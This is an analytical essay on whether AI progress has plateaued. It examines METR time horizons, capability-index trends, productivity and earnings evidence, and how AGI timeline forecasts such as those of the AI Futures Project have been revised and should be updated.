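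How much this matters depends on how easily someone can check the work. Suppose a task takes a person T hours, the AI succeeds with probability p, checking its attempt takes c hours, and the person redoes the task after a failure. The person's expected time is c + (1 − p)T, which is less than T whenever c is less than pT. A 16-hour task with a 50% success rate is therefore worth handing over if checking takes less than eight hours. If checking takes one hour, the expected time is 9 hours at 50% success and 4.2 hours at 80%. A company that sends AI output straight to its customers without checking it may need a success rate of 99% or more. Such a company might find no new use for AI even after the 50% horizon had doubled several times.

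### Tasks that nobody designed as a test

Benchmarks may also contain the wrong kind of task. Witkin lists several ways METR's tasks differ from ordinary work: software scores them, no other agents are involved, resources are rarely scarce, and mistakes seldom have lasting consequences. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) adds that tasks at work often depend on other tasks and other people, and that their goals can change partway through.

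OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether its coding agents had succeeded at a large sample of real tasks from its researchers, and to estimate how long each task would have taken a person. Naam read the resulting chart as showing that agents succeeded without human help on 86% of tasks shorter than 15 minutes, and that their 80% horizon from January to July 2026 was about 15 minutes. Extrapolating METR's trend with ECI scores would give GPT-5.6 Sol a horizon of about four hours, 16 times as long. Naam also found that the July results were similar to the average for the whole period, which looks like a plateau.

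The chart is much better evidence of a low level than of a flat trend. An average over January to July is centred on mid-April, three months before the middle of July. Even if the horizon had doubled every four months, July's figure would be only 1.7 times the average, or 25 minutes instead of 15. Researchers also used agents more as the year went on, so later months may carry more weight in the average, which would shrink the difference further. A difference that small would be hard to see on a chart that groups tasks into broad ranges of length.

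OpenAI reported that success rates "generally increased" across several of these ranges. It has an interest in showing progress, and its analysis leaves out sessions whose outcome was unclear. But it also reports that researchers were handing over longer and more high-level tasks, which could hide improvement.

Suppose half of the tasks researchers give a model are easy and half are hard, and it succeeds at 95% of the easy ones and 60% of the hard ones, for an average of 77.5%. A better model raises these rates to 97% and 70%, so researchers delegate more hard tasks, until these make up 70% of the total. The average is then 78.1%, almost the same as before. Sorting tasks by length corrects for only part of this, since two one-hour tasks can differ greatly in difficulty.

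The gap between 15 minutes and four hours needs a different explanation. Some interventions would happen with any model, for instance when a researcher changes their mind. If a tenth of tasks involve one, an overall success rate of 80% means the agent succeeds on 89% of the rest. With a k of 0.6, the 89% horizon is a little under half the 80% horizon, so this would explain a factor of about two in the 16-fold gap. Naam acknowledges that the two kinds of task aren't directly comparable, but a gap this large suggests real research is much harder for AI than METR's tasks are.

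In OpenAI's later figures, the share of two-to-four-hour tasks that agents completed on their own doubled between March and October 2026, but Naam pointed out that the 80% horizon grew far more slowly than forecasts had implied. This may be because agents improved mainly on longer tasks that they used to fail, while still failing short ones nearly as often. If so, a researcher would see progress when delegating an afternoon's work but little change in how often small requests go wrong.

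The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes how METR compared older and newer AI models on a live project, the NanoGPT speedrun, in which volunteers compete to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR started six models from the record as it stood in March 2026 and let each spend up to $10,000 per run. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, as their apparent gains turned out to be noise. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, which came out eight or nine months after GPT-5, made training about 1% and 1.5% faster, respectively.

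Human contributors need roughly $2,500 worth of work for each 1% gain, though METR considers this figure very uncertain. The newer models could do something the older ones couldn't, but people would probably have achieved more with a $10,000 budget. Training speed is also easy to measure, so the comparison doesn't show whether models are improving at work that is hard to judge.

### From more code to more earnings

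Evidence from outside the AI companies is mostly about what people produce with AI, which depends on their organisations as well as on the models. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier.

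Developers who used every kind of AI coding tool, from autocomplete to autonomous agents, made 180% more commits (saved sets of changes to a program). But they worked on only 50% more projects and published only 30% more releases. In four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose moderately, but their total use in the first three months after launch did not rise.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to the stages that people still carry out, such as reviewing code. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. A simplified version of their model with a single stage shows what this implies. If X is the amount of code, H is the human effort spent on it and both have equal weight, output is

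Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3).

Code (X), human work (H) and output (Y) all start at 1, and H stays fixed. Output rises by 14% if the amount of code rises by 40%, by 24% if it rises by 180%, and by only 26% if code becomes unlimited. Beyond a certain point, a better code-writing model hardly affects the number of releases unless it also takes over some of the human work. A flat count of releases would therefore be better evidence about the human stages than about the models.

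However, releases rose across generations of tools. Autocomplete alone raised them by 10%, compared with 30% for all the tools together, and the effects tracked the timing of major model launches. This is modest evidence that better AI made a practical difference. The study doesn't cover software that companies build for internal use, and Quartz (2026) notes that code written today may not ship for months. The marketplace results are harder to interpret because the new apps may have been poor, or people may not have found them yet.

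Company earnings show even less change. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports McKinsey's annual survey, which collected 1,719 responses in May and June. About 37% of respondents said AI had contributed to their organisation's earnings before interest and taxes. The figure was 39% a year earlier, according to IT Brief Australia. Over the same year, the share of large organisations scaling up their use of AI agents rose from 27% to 40%, and 80% of respondents in 2026 said AI had made them more productive.

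The 37% figure counts organisations that report any effect, so it wouldn't rise if the ones already benefiting doubled their gains. The share that credit AI with at least 5% of earnings and call its impact significant stayed at about 6%, which is better evidence that large gains haven't spread. Both figures are respondents' own estimates.

They also reflect organisations more than AI. Most firms can buy the same models, so differences in ability between models can't explain much of why a few firms report large gains and most report none. Tinkoff and colleagues found that redesigning work around AI distinguished the successful firms from the rest. The flat figure does show that a year of better models was not enough by itself to spread the gains to more firms.

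Noahpinion argues in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* that organisations usually adopt a technology once it becomes useful enough to pay for itself, and that productivity then rises quickly for a while. If AI follows this pattern, an industry's earnings could stay flat for years while AI steadily improves, then rise suddenly.

### Specialised gains and everyday mistakes

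Lovely argued in TIME in January 2025 that AI seemed to have plateaued because its progress had become invisible to most people. In June 2023, the best model barely beat chance on a set of very hard science questions. By September 2024, o1 outscored human experts on them. Few people ask chatbots such questions, so most would miss this improvement, but they could easily notice simple mistakes such as miscounting the letters in "strawberry".

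A large fall in the error rate can be easy to overlook. Suppose someone asks 100 questions a month and the share of wrong answers drops from 10% to 2%. They still see two mistakes a month, enough to keep believing that AI can't be trusted. For a task that needs 20 correct steps in a row, the same improvement raises the chance of success from 12% to 67%, if errors are independent and the model can't correct them. People who use AI for quick questions might therefore barely notice an improvement that would be obvious to people who use it for long tasks.

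Programmers are a difficult case for this argument. They can judge AI's work in one of the fields where benchmark scores have risen most, so by this reasoning they should have grown more enthusiastic. But in Stack Overflow's 2025 survey of developers, favourable views of AI tools fell from 70% to 60%. Dubach reports in *93% of developers use AI coding tools. Productivity hasn’t moved* that 66% named answers that were "almost right but not quite" as their top frustration.

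Opinions of tools can worsen while the tools improve, if expectations rise faster or reluctant people start using them. The survey also came early, since autonomous coding agents became widely available only in mid-2025. At the start of 2026, the median OpenAI researcher used agents only modestly, but by mid-August the median had risen to more than $600 worth of computing a day at OpenAI's public prices. The researchers don't pay those prices themselves, so this is better evidence that they find agents useful than that the benefits exceed the cost.

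A reader's comment on Newport's essay suggests other reasons why a specialist might see no progress. The commenter, who has a PhD in a narrow field, could use only GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 for most work because their employer had approved nothing newer. When they tried GPT-5's reasoning mode on a puzzle from work, the answer was possibly better than GPT-4.1's would have been, but it was still wrong and cited invented references. This is only one person's experience, but many people may be judging AI by old models, and those who need a correct answer get no more use from one that is less wrong.

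People can also be wrong about the direction of an effect. In a METR trial cited by Quartz, developers believed AI had made them 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. They overestimated AI, while people who see a plateau may underestimate it, but in both cases a measurement is more reliable than an impression.

### Comparing old and new answers blind

A blind comparison could distinguish between these explanations. Researchers would take tasks that people had recently done for their own purposes, run each one on a current model and one from a year or two earlier, and hide which model gave each answer.

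| Why people see a plateau | Everyday tasks | Specialised tasks, judged by specialists |
|---|---|---|
| They compare each model with last month's | New model clearly preferred | New model clearly preferred |
| The gains are in specialised work | About even | New model clearly preferred |
| Progress outside benchmarks has stalled | About even | About even |

The test would usually need only about 200 independent comparisons to tell a 60% preference for the new model from an even split. Researchers should also ask whether each answer was good enough to use. People might prefer the new model's answers 80% of the time and still find few of them usable, which would make both sides of the argument partly right. Developers eventually withdraw old models, so researchers would have to run them while they are available or collect answers people had saved.

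METR's speedrun experiment resembles such a comparison, but it measures training time instead of using human judges. Its results are evidence against a complete stall, because the newer models made gains where the older ones made none. But the experiment covers only one technical task and can't show what people would find on their own.

### Plateaus that rising scores can't rule out

For some people the plateau is real and likely to last. If a 2024 model already handled everything they ask, no later model can do much better for them, just as no model can improve much on a saturated benchmark. Their impression is accurate, but they can infer almost nothing from it about progress on harder tasks.

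A plateau in very high reliability is also possible. There is fairly good evidence against a stall at 80% success on METR's tasks, but a business that wants to remove human checks needs 99%, and no one has measured progress at that level. The slow growth of OpenAI's internal 80% horizon is a sign that reliability on real tasks may improve more slowly than METR's figures suggest.

Earnings and finished software could stay flat for longer than either, because they also depend on how quickly organisations change. That would be a plateau in AI's benefits, and it could end without the models improving any faster, once companies reorganise or AI takes over the stages of work that delay the rest.

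A plateau would matter most in work that is hard to check, because most jobs involve some of it and benchmarks mostly leave it out. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* lists the gap between AI's performance on clean and messy work as one of the four biggest unresolved questions in forecasting AGI. The best attempts to measure this gap so far include simulated vending machines and a real café and shop run by AI managers. OpenAI's data suggest that the gap is large, but AI could still be improving quickly at both kinds of work. Testing successive models on the same messy tasks would show whether the gap is closing.

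## How should forecasts use these trends?

Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a 50% time horizon of about 12 hours. Reaching 167 hours, about a month of full-time work, would take a 14-fold increase, or log₂(167/12) ≈ 3.8 doublings. The forecast date depends mainly on which doubling time the forecaster picks.

| Doubling time | Where it comes from | Time to 167 hours | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
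| 89 days | METR's fit to models since 2024 | 11 months | January 2027 |
| 4 months | The UK AI Security Institute's figure for the 80% horizon, rounded | 15 months | May 2027 |
| 7 months | METR's original trend, 2019 to 2025 | 27 months | April 2028 |

All three doubling times are defensible, yet the first and last dates are 15 months apart. A single release changes the forecast much less if the forecaster starts from the fitted line. Suppose 12 models, released two months apart, have doubled their horizons exactly every four months, and a thirteenth has a horizon twice as long as the line predicts. Refitting the line shortens the doubling time only to about 3.75 months and raises the line at the thirteenth model's release date by about a quarter of a doubling. Together, these changes make the forecast date for 167 hours two months earlier.

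Starting from the latest measurement is riskier. METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 60.6 hours. At four months per doubling, the forecast reaches 167 hours in 20 months from the low end and in 6 months from the high end. Todd judged Opus 4.6 to be slightly above the trend line, so the dates in the table are probably a little early.

The choice of success rate affects the forecast about as much as the choice of fitting period. Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of 70 minutes, so 167 hours at 80% success is 7.2 doublings away. If each doubling takes four months, a model would reach that horizon in June 2028, more than a year later than at 50% success.

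Nobody can check these dates with METR's current tasks, because no task takes people longer than 30 hours. Even the long tasks are poorly calibrated. As of January 2026, METR had timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest.

Many forecasters also expect the doublings to speed up. Todd gives the usual reason, that a model with the planning and error-correction skills for tasks lasting weeks should manage tasks lasting months too. A reader of his essay objected that this isn't true of people, since a junior programmer who can complete multiweek tasks is not automatically ready to guide a project that lasts years.

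This disagreement about the shape of the curve hardly affects near-term forecasts, but it matters a great deal for forecasts several years ahead. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, 3.8 doublings take 13 months, compared with 15 if every doubling takes four months. Twelve doublings take 29 months instead of 48.

### A forecast made just before reasoning models

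Ho and colleagues extrapolated the trend on their combined benchmark scale, on which GPT-5 scored 2.65. The frontier had been rising by 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), so they projected a score of about 4.4 by October 2028. They translated this into a time horizon of 17 weeks (interval 2.6 to 30 weeks).

Under the conversion formula, scores of 4.4 to 4.5 correspond to roughly 1,900 to 2,800 hours. The figure of 11 to 17 weeks counts all 168 hours in a week, so it represents about a year or more of work at 40 hours a week.

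They also checked how such a forecast would have done in September 2024, a date they chose to be as unfavourable as possible because the first reasoning models were just arriving. It would have slightly underestimated the following year's progress. Every model that later raised the frontier in their data was a reasoning model.

"Slightly" may understate the error, depending on which past rate the forecaster had used. Their fit puts the rate before April 2024 at 0.352 units a year. At that rate, a forecaster starting from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score of 1.81 in June 2024 would have expected about 2.2 by August 2025. GPT-5 scored 2.65 that month, so the forecast would have missed just over half of the gain.

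Even a careful fit to the scores up to September 2024 could not have predicted the effect of reasoning models, because those scores would have looked the same whether or not the models were about to arrive. A trend line averages the effects of what developers have already done, so it can't account for a new method.

A forecaster can allow for a change in the trend without knowing what would cause it. Suppose the rate is 14 ECI points a year, with a 15% chance that it doubles during the coming year and a 15% chance that it halves. If a change comes halfway through the year, the gain is 21 points after a doubling, 10.5 after a halving and 14 otherwise. The average is 14.5, close to the original 14, but the forecast now gives a 30% chance to outcomes that simply extending the trend line would make very unlikely.

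### Signs of a coming change

Evidence about a break has to come from the things that drive progress. Growth in computing power is the easiest to follow from outside. Ho and colleagues' estimates give a rough idea of how much it matters. They model ability as

C = k ln F + b,

where F is the computing power used in training, k is how much extra computing power helps, and b is the quality of the algorithms. Three families of Meta's Llama models gave an average k of 0.168, and better algorithms added about 0.3 units a year at the frontier. To supply the remaining 0.25 of the 0.55 units, training compute would have to grow about 4.5-fold a year.

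On these figures, the frontier gains about 13 ECI points a year. The gain would fall to about 10 points if compute only doubled each year, and to about 7 if compute stopped growing. The true effect could be quite different, because Ho and colleagues' estimate of the contribution from algorithms ranges from 0.1 to 0.5 units a year. Researchers also need compute to test new algorithms, so algorithmic progress would probably slow too if compute stopped growing.

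Companies have to commit to spending plans and to orders for chips and data centres well before a training run, so cuts in these would be the first sign of a compute slowdown. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) count trends in computing power and investment among the few inputs with real predictive value.

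Chip rental prices are harder to interpret. Todd reports that the price of computing power had historically fallen by about 30% a year, but rose by 30% in the four months before he wrote. He would take further rises as a sign that AI's work was becoming more valuable. But a chip shortage would also raise prices, and it would slow training.

If reinforcement learning is running out of easy improvements, the first sign would be that it takes up a growing share of training budgets, but companies rarely disclose that share. Outsiders would probably first see progress in mathematics and programming, where reinforcement learning has helped most, slow towards the pace of other subjects. A slowdown in all subjects at once would point to another cause, such as limits on computing power.

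AI assistance in research should show up inside companies before it affects public scores, as it did in METR's assessment of Anthropic. Most available indicators are indirect. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. From this, Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's effective output. His calculation assumes that each line of code is as good and as concise as before, and others at METR disagree with his conclusion.

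Sarma and colleagues suggest reassessing forecasts when certain observable events occur. For instance, a planner who expects AGI to take decades should reconsider if AI systems can complete multiweek software projects on their own, or if AI substantially automates more than half of AI research. The first is much easier to verify than the second, since only AI companies know how much of their research AI is doing.

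### How far a flat quarter should move a forecast

Suppose a forecaster believes that the ECI frontier gains 14 points a year, give or take 3, and then measures no progress at all. The standard way to combine the two is to weight each rate by one over the square of its error:

new estimate = (14/3² + 0/s²) / (1/3² + 1/s²).

Here s is the error in the measured rate, calculated with the formula for a fitted slope. The table assumes that scores scatter around the trend by one point.

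| Time without measured progress | Error of the measured rate | New estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months, 3 scores | 5.7 points a year | 11.0 ± 2.7 |
| 6 months, 4 scores | 2.7 | 6.2 ± 2.0 |
| 1 year, 7 scores | 1.1 | 1.7 ± 1.0 |

After one flat quarter, the forecaster should still expect about 11 points a year. After a flat year, the estimate falls below 2, and the earlier belief has little effect on it. With the 1.2-point scatter in Epoch's records, the estimates would be about 12 after a quarter and 2.5 after a year.

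The flat stretch between GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro offers a rough test of how much to lower a forecast when progress seems to stall. A forecaster who cut the expected rate to 11 points a year on 17 November 2025, the day before the stretch ended, would have predicted a gain of about 6 points by 9 June 2026, but the frontier gained 12. Even this cautious cut was too large, though assuming the flat stretch would continue would have led to a worse forecast of almost no gain.

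The calculation assumes that the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, that the rate was constant during the quarter, and that the forecaster chose the quarter in advance. The error in the fitted long-run rate is only about 0.6, so the ±3 has to cover any doubt about whether the old rate still applies.

A bell curve centred on 14 points a year leaves almost no chance of a complete stop. Suppose the forecaster instead gives a 5% chance that progress has stopped, and otherwise expects 14 ± 3. A measured rate of zero over a quarter is about 12 times as likely if progress has stopped as if it hasn't. The odds of a stop rise from 1:19 to 12:19, a probability of 39%, and the average estimate falls to about 7 points a year. Two forecasters can reasonably reach estimates of 11 and 7 from the same flat quarter if the second gave a sudden stop a higher probability beforehand.

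A lower rate can also make the forecast date less certain. At 14 ± 3 points a year, a gain of 30 points takes between 1.8 and 2.7 years. At 11 ± 2.7 points a year, it takes between 2.2 and 3.6 years, a wider range even though the error in the rate is smaller. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, made a similar point when a reader asked whether another year of data would narrow its forecasts. It expected that the data would do so on average, but said it might become less confident if progress looked slower, because the possible dates would then spread over more years.

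### How published forecasts moved after GPT-5

AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists how two of the group's forecasters, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, have revised their median dates for AGI. They define AGI as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The April 2026 row applies the shift of about a year and a half they announced that month.

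| Forecast made | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

Both medians moved later in the months around GPT-5's launch, but Lifland mainly gave other reasons. He shifted his by two years in July, before the launch, and attributed the change to corrections to the group's forecasting model and to evidence that AI tools could slow programmers down. He shifted it again in November after early results from a new model. Kokotajlo moved his date in August after a conversation with Greenblatt, and in November he said things were going somewhat slower than in *AI 2027*.

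Press coverage made these shifts look larger. The AI Futures Project complained that the Guardian and other outlets had compared its old most likely year, 2027, with newer median dates. When a forecast has a long tail of late dates, the median falls after the most likely year, so comparing the two shows a delay even if the forecast hasn't changed. eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* quotes the AI risk expert Malcolm Murray, who thought AI's uneven progress was pushing many forecasts later. Within months, Kokotajlo and Lifland had moved their forecasts earlier again.

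AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives enough detail about that reversal to separate some of its causes. Its forecasts here are for an earlier milestone, the Automated Coder, which arrives when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

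In the update, Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, partly because of new horizon data for models such as Opus 4.6 and partly because the switch to METR's newer task suite changed the measurements. He also lowered the 80% horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

A simple extrapolation shows roughly how much the last two changes matter. Getting from Opus 4.6's 70 minutes to three working years, or about 6,000 hours, takes 12.3 doublings, which is 68 months at 5.5 months each. Shortening the doubling time to four months cuts a year and a half, and lowering the target to one working year cuts another six months. The lower target accounts for about a quarter of the change, or a third if it is applied first. The group's own model produced a smaller total shift because it lets progress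 speed up over time.

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project moved its forecast dates slightly earlier and made larger changes to its methods. It added forecasts based on AI companies' revenue and on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. In the simplest version of the uplift forecast, the amount by which uplift exceeds 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo put current uplift at 2, the doubling time of the excess at 5 months and the uplift needed for an Automated Coder at 20. With these estimates, the excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months.

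The answer depends heavily on current uplift, which nobody has measured well. It would be 13 months if uplift were already 4, the average in an Anthropic staff survey, and 44 months if it were 1.04, which Kokotajlo considers roughly a lower bound. He was struck that time horizons, revenue and uplift gave similar dates, but the same few people chose the inputs for all three and acknowledged that they might have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views.

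The August update also clarified that the dates assume AI development goes as fast as technically feasible. Some of the forecasters had already assumed this, although the group's earlier documentation implied that they allowed for government intervention and other delays. A reader who takes the new dates as unconditional forecasts will expect AGI too soon.

Small changes in one person's forecast are weak evidence about AI, because some come only from further thought. One forecaster, commenting on the LessWrong copy of *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), first placed himself between Kokotajlo and Lifland, then corrected this to close to Lifland on both milestones. He said that the change came mostly from thinking more carefully and that his views were not very stable.

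Larger groups of forecasters have also moved their dates earlier. According to Sarma and colleagues, predictions on the forecasting site Metaculus for its two definitions of AGI went from 50 years away to five years away as of 2025. They describe this as part of a shift over about five years, so it is weak evidence of how people reacted to GPT-5.

They also cite a large survey of AI experts, published in October 2025, in which the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in the previous survey. But the experts answered in 2023, long before GPT-5. Rewording the question could also shift their answers by 10 to 15 years, about as much as the revision. When asked about the full automation of labour, the experts gave a median date of 2116.

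### How short-range forecasts turned out

Dates for AGI will take years to check, but several narrower forecasts already have outcomes.

| Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Wildeford: GPT-5's 50% horizon would be 2 hours 54 minutes | 2 hours 17 minutes, well within his range |
| Ho and colleagues: a rate of progress equal to 13 ECI points a year, which implies 164 in early September 2026 and 166.5 in early November | 166, then 173.4 |
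| Todd: Claude Mythos Preview's 80% horizon would be about 6 hours | About 3 hours |
| Greenblatt: a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to Zvi | METR estimated about 2 times at Anthropic, with a range from 1.3 to 3 |
| *AI 2027*: the pace of its scenario from April 2025 | 70% to 90% as fast, by the AI Futures Project's own grading |

The errors go in both directions. Ho and colleagues' line was close for a year, until Claude Fable 5.2 scored above even the fast end of their range, about 170. Todd's guess was too high by a factor of two, although three hours was still well above the 70 minutes of Opus 4.6, released just two months earlier. The top of Greenblatt's range only reaches the bottom of METR's, though METR studied only one company.

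*AI 2027* predicted technology more accurately than politics and public opinion. Its authors thought their section on coding automation in early 2026 was accurate, and they predicted that the best Chinese models would be about six months behind, close to the measured seven. But China had apparently not consolidated its AI projects as the scenario predicted, and their largest numerical error was in how important AI would seem to the public.

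Their estimate of the overall pace was about 65% in April 2026. Part of the later rise to 70–90% may come from changes in the grading, because by August they had dropped some older predictions about benchmarks and computing power.

These forecasts are too few and too different from one another to show whether anyone is well calibrated, and they are only the ones that happened to receive attention. Sarma and colleagues name the lack of resolved forecasts as one of the field's main weaknesses. Forecasters have also erred together before. In July 2022, Lifland wrote that he and the crowd had "badly underestimated progress" on two benchmarks, MMLU and the mathematics test MATH.

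Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* forecasts that by early 2027, AI will perhaps double the speed of research engineering inside frontier companies and succeed more often than not on tasks that would take one of their engineers a full working day. Anthropic had predicted far more, and Redwood Research expects that prediction to be clearly wrong by mid-2027. It warns that if companies don't release their most capable models promptly, outsiders may have to wait to find out.

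### A working procedure

A forecaster can avoid many of these problems by making a few choices before looking at the latest scores.

1. Plot scores by date, not by model number or order of release. Draw the frontier and each company's best model separately, use a single edition of the index, and date every model by the same event, such as its public launch.
2. Use several scales. The ECI covers general capability, and METR's 80% horizon still has room to grow. A record of success on real work, such as OpenAI's, covers some of what both leave out. If only one of them flattens, check first whether it has run out of hard tasks.
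3. Fix the fitting window and the forecast distance in advance, as Epoch AI did when it chose six months as its main test. Then report how the answer changes with other reasonable windows.
4. Start from the fitted line, and include a chance that the rate will change. State whether the forecast assumes continued growth in computing power and no deliberate slowdown.
5. Write down which results would change the forecast, and by how much. When revising it, list new data, new methods and new definitions separately.

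The fifth step matters most after a surprise such as Claude Fable 5.2. At the end of June 2027, the frontier should be at about 175 if the pre-Mythos trend line still holds, 182 if Fable 5.2 was a lasting one-off jump, and 192 if the rate doubled in April 2026. These values are far enough apart to distinguish despite the usual scatter, if Epoch's new method hasn't shifted the scale.

The lowest of them would look like a plateau. The old line doesn't reach Fable 5.2's score of 173.4 until May 2027, so the frontier could stay flat for six months after that release without falling below its earlier trend. A forecaster who wrote this down in November would know that a flat stretch like this was evidence against a doubled rate, but not against progress of 13 or 14 points a year.
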